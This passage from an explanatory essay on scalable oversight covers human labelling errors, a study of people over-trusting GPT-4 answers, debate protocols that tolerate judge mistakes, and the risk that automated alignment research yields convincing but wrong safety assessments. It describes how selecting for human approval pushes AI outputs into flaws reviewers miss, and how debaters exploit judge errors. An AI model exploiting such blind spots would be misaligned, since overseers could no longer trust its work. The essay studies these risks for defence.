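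For example, suppose classifier A is right and B is wrong on 5% of cases, B is right and A is wrong on another 3%, and they agree on the rest. A is then 2 points more accurate. If people are right only 20% of the time on the first group and 90% on the second, single labels will show B ahead by 5.4 points on average. Taking the majority of three labels per case will show B ahead by 6.8. With either method, a larger labeling budget increases confidence in the wrong conclusion.

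Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels on a small sample, to check that the instructions and the chosen labellers give labels that are usually right. They also list exceptions to the theorem, including when unlabelled data is expensive or when someone needs a precise accuracy figure instead of a ranking. The second exception matters here because the search for failure regions depends on how far accuracy is from chance.

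Earlier work asked a different question, which was how to label data for training a classifier. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, found that relabelling pays in three circumstances:

- The classifier is flexible enough to fit the mistakes in its training labels. A rule that must use a single age threshold to define "senior citizen" can ignore a few wrong labels, while a deep decision tree will learn them.
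- Labellers are moderately accurate, at roughly 65% to 75%. At 55%, a few extra labels barely improve the majority, and near 100% there is little left to improve.
- The budget is small. In one simulation with labellers who were 75% accurate, single labels overtook repeated ones only at around 60,000 labels.

On 12 real datasets with simulated labellers who were right 55% of the time, relabelling gave a better classifier on only the five with at least 100 features. This study also assumes that every labeller is right more than half the time. An earlier paper, *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008), reports that labelling everything several times can be worthwhile as soon as unlabelled cases cost money, and that relabelling only carefully chosen cases is generally better still.

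Other studies give very different numbers of ratings per input. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) tests explanations for the parts of a neural network using crowdsourced ratings at $0.004 each, and finds that one or two raters per input give the lowest expected error for most budgets. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that collecting as many as 100 responses per input can make a comparison of two models more reproducible than spreading the same total over more inputs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that the best number rises when the analysis accounts for each rater's habits across inputs, from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

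Much of this conflict probably arises because the studies define the truth differently. The two papers that favour many raters treat the variation between people's responses as part of the result, whereas someone looking for failure regions usually wants one correct answer per case. For that purpose, it is sensible to label most cases once and have experts or a differently informed group label a random subset a second time. Second labels from the same kind of person would show how strongly that group leans towards an answer, but not whether the answer is right.

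### When people see the model's answer first

People can also develop a failure region because of how they work. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how people evaluate an answer from an AI system they know is usually right.

Recchia and colleagues first reanalysed transcripts from a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On the factual questions, close questioning of the model did not seem to explain the improvement. Conversations that ended in a right answer had fewer human turns on average (4.5 against 5.6), and accuracy was highest when there was no conversation at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This beats either party alone, but it catches none of the model's errors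 on questions that people can't answer themselves. On a second task, which required information from long stories, conversation length made no clear difference.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone scored 75%. People who talked to it scored 69%, and those who also saw its arguments for both options scored 73%.

The main experiment had 106 participants and 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants gave an initial probability for each option, saw GPT-4's answer, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and then gave a final probability. They knew that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75% were actually correct. Half the participants also received research guidance that GPT-4 had written for checking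 each answer.

The guidance did not help. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. Neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. Research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers even when they were wrong, though the increase was smaller for wrong answers. Many took finding no contradicting information as support for an answer. For the wrong answers, experts judged only 39% of the suggested lines of research likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

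Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested simple methods on non-experts, and that stronger methods or expert judges might do better. The result is still a good reason to hide the classifier's answer from people who label cases for an audit. Suppose labelers who see the answer accept it without question half the time and otherwise label correctly. In the running example's failure region, the apparent accuracy becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 20% = 60%, and the region disappears from the results. The result is also a reason to be careful with the check that uses more time, because extra time without expertise can strengthen a wrong belief.

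### A debate protocol that allows for human error

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly. Two AI debaters argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides between them. The theory compares this with a computation that breaks a hard question into small ones, each answered by a person. This computation is too large to run in full, so the debaters direct the judge to the few small questions that matter. If people answer those questions incorrectly, the result can be wrong no matter how well the debate works.

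*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to tolerate some of these errors. It assumes people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, under some distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may choose a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the judge answers a marked question during the debate, Bob can replace that answer with any answer he likes.

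If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such change. If the assumption holds, she cannot win with a false claim by exploiting human error, because Bob can mark the questions that people get wrong and supply the right answers.

The drawback is that some true claims also lose. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule 100 answers. If Alice's argument needs all 50 of its answers to be right, Bob can defeat it by changing one. If it needs a majority of 1,000 answers and 700 support her, Bob can only reduce her support to 600, and she still wins. If 550 support her, he can reduce that to 450, and she loses even if all 550 were right.

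Real debaters have limited computing power, and Irving is unsure what guarantee would still hold for them. Bob could then mark only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently, so he might miss human errors that have no short description. His rule is also far too large to write down. Irving suggests storing a snapshot of Bob, named Cliff, and asking it about each question separately. Judges can use random sampling to check that Cliff doesn't mark too many questions. But Cliff would have to work out its strategy for the whole debate in advance, which may be very hard.

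*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes progress on limited debaters. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob either disputes one or shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. Suppose her claim is true if most published papers support it, and she says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob can then check a random paper from her two thirds, with at least a one in four chance (1/6 ÷ 2/3) of exposing a false sub-claim. If she had claimed 50 papers out of 99, he might have to check all 50, so the protocol rejects that argument.

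This limits how much one bad sub-claim can matter, but a person still judges the sub-claim at the end, and the proof takes that judgment as given. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) do without the second debater when changing a small fraction of the human answers would not change a computation's result. They suggest meeting this condition by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer of several people. That works against random mistakes, but not in a human failure region unless the new wording makes people more likely to answer correctly.

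There is some evidence that debate can correct mistaken judges. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate two-option questions about little-known technologies in front of non-experts. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one assigned answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). With the best method for groups, a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, so about a third of the group decisions were still wrong.

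### Rare among natural questions, common after optimisation

The assumption that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions depends on how often each question occurs. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, such as the questions people normally face, from the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. A region with a tiny mass under the natural distribution can have a very large mass under the induced one, because debaters learn to ask whatever helps them win.

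The same thing happens whenever a system selects for human approval. Suppose an AI system writes reports, and 1% of its drafts have a hidden flaw that makes people rate them above every sound draft. If the system submits the first draft it writes, 1% of its reports are flawed. If it writes several and submits the one that people would rate highest, it submits a flawed report whenever at least one draft is flawed:

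| Drafts per report | Share of submitted reports with the flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

People are no worse at judging the drafts than before, but the selection has moved the cases into the region where their judgment fails. Training a system on human ratings can have a similar effect, even if no one explicitly compares drafts.

Bob's allowance has a problem under either distribution. If ε is 1% of natural questions, he can overrule the judge on the whole flawed region, however often the debate goes there. But he can also overrule every answer in an honest debate about an unusual subject that makes up less than 1% of natural questions, so Alice could never win that debate. If ε is 1% of the induced questions, he has less power over honest debates, but the assumption may be false, because people might be wrong on 63% of those questions.

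Anyone can sample from the induced distribution by running the trained system, so an audit of human judgment should use the system's current output. About three of 300 random first drafts would have the hidden flaw, compared with about 190 of 300 reports that were each chosen from 100 drafts. The audit also needs repeating after further training, because the system's output may have moved to a different region where human labels are wrong.

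### Whether the error fraction can be measured

Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's proposal, asked how anyone could set ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but for many important questions there are no correct answers to compare with people's answers.

Irving gave two replies. The first was that spending more resources, such as using teams with more expertise and time, sometimes gives more accurate answers. Comparing those answers with ordinary ones gives some information about ε if the question distribution is known, which Irving admits is hard. The second was that developers could otherwise raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. Irving called this option "not amazing" in effect, but expected that developers would have to choose some safety settings that way.

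The first reply gives at best a lower limit on people's error rate. Suppose an expert team reviews 300 random questions and overturns the ordinary judges on six. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%, but this leaves out every question that the experts also got wrong. The second reply gives the largest ε that developers can tolerate before the system stops being useful, and people's true error rate may be higher than that.

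Dai also offered an analogy in which the judge can answer any question about whether a given computer program eventually stops, and the debate concerns one particular program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob could overrule all of them. This is a more extreme form of the difficulty with unusual subjects, and Irving's reply did not address it.

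Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single fraction is too simple to describe human error. Tiredness and haste tend to produce scattered mistakes, while manipulation produces predictable ones. An ε measured on rested judges and neutral questions may therefore be too low for judges facing a system that has learned to persuade them.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives guarantees that depend on similar quantities, for a person who checks a single model's answer over several rounds. The guarantees require limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Anyone using the guarantees has to supply both limits for their own application.

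### Errors that reviewers are least likely to notice

The problem is most serious where nobody can safely find out the right answer. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this argument about using AI agents to research how to keep more advanced AI systems safe. They argue that such research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. All four authors, including Irving, work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

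Their argument begins with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge with systematic errors, such as deciding what a laboratory test implies about a system's behaviour in use. Agents trained on people's ratings of such work learn to produce what people approve of, so the remaining errors are mostly ones that reviewers don't notice, as with the flawed drafts above. Agents may also make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers have no practice in spotting.

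Combining many pieces of evidence can make this worse. Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances were independent, the chance that all ten are misleading would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%. Such shared causes of error are more likely when agents share training data or reviewers share biases.

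In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose mistakes of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues point out that here people might discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous system. They also doubt that existing forms of debate would solve the problem, because these assume that a person can judge each small question correctly and that the answers are easy to combine.

The paper argues that this could happen but does not measure how often reviewers miss such errors. It proposes two sources of test tasks with known answers. One is work that experts can judge easily and non-experts cannot, so researchers can give non-experts different kinds of help and compare their judgments with the experts'. The other is research that people completed after the agents' training data ends, so the results are known but the agents have not seen them. Both would show where particular reviewers fail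 on particular tasks. Extending the results to questions no expert can yet answer would still require assuming that people fail on those questions in similar ways.
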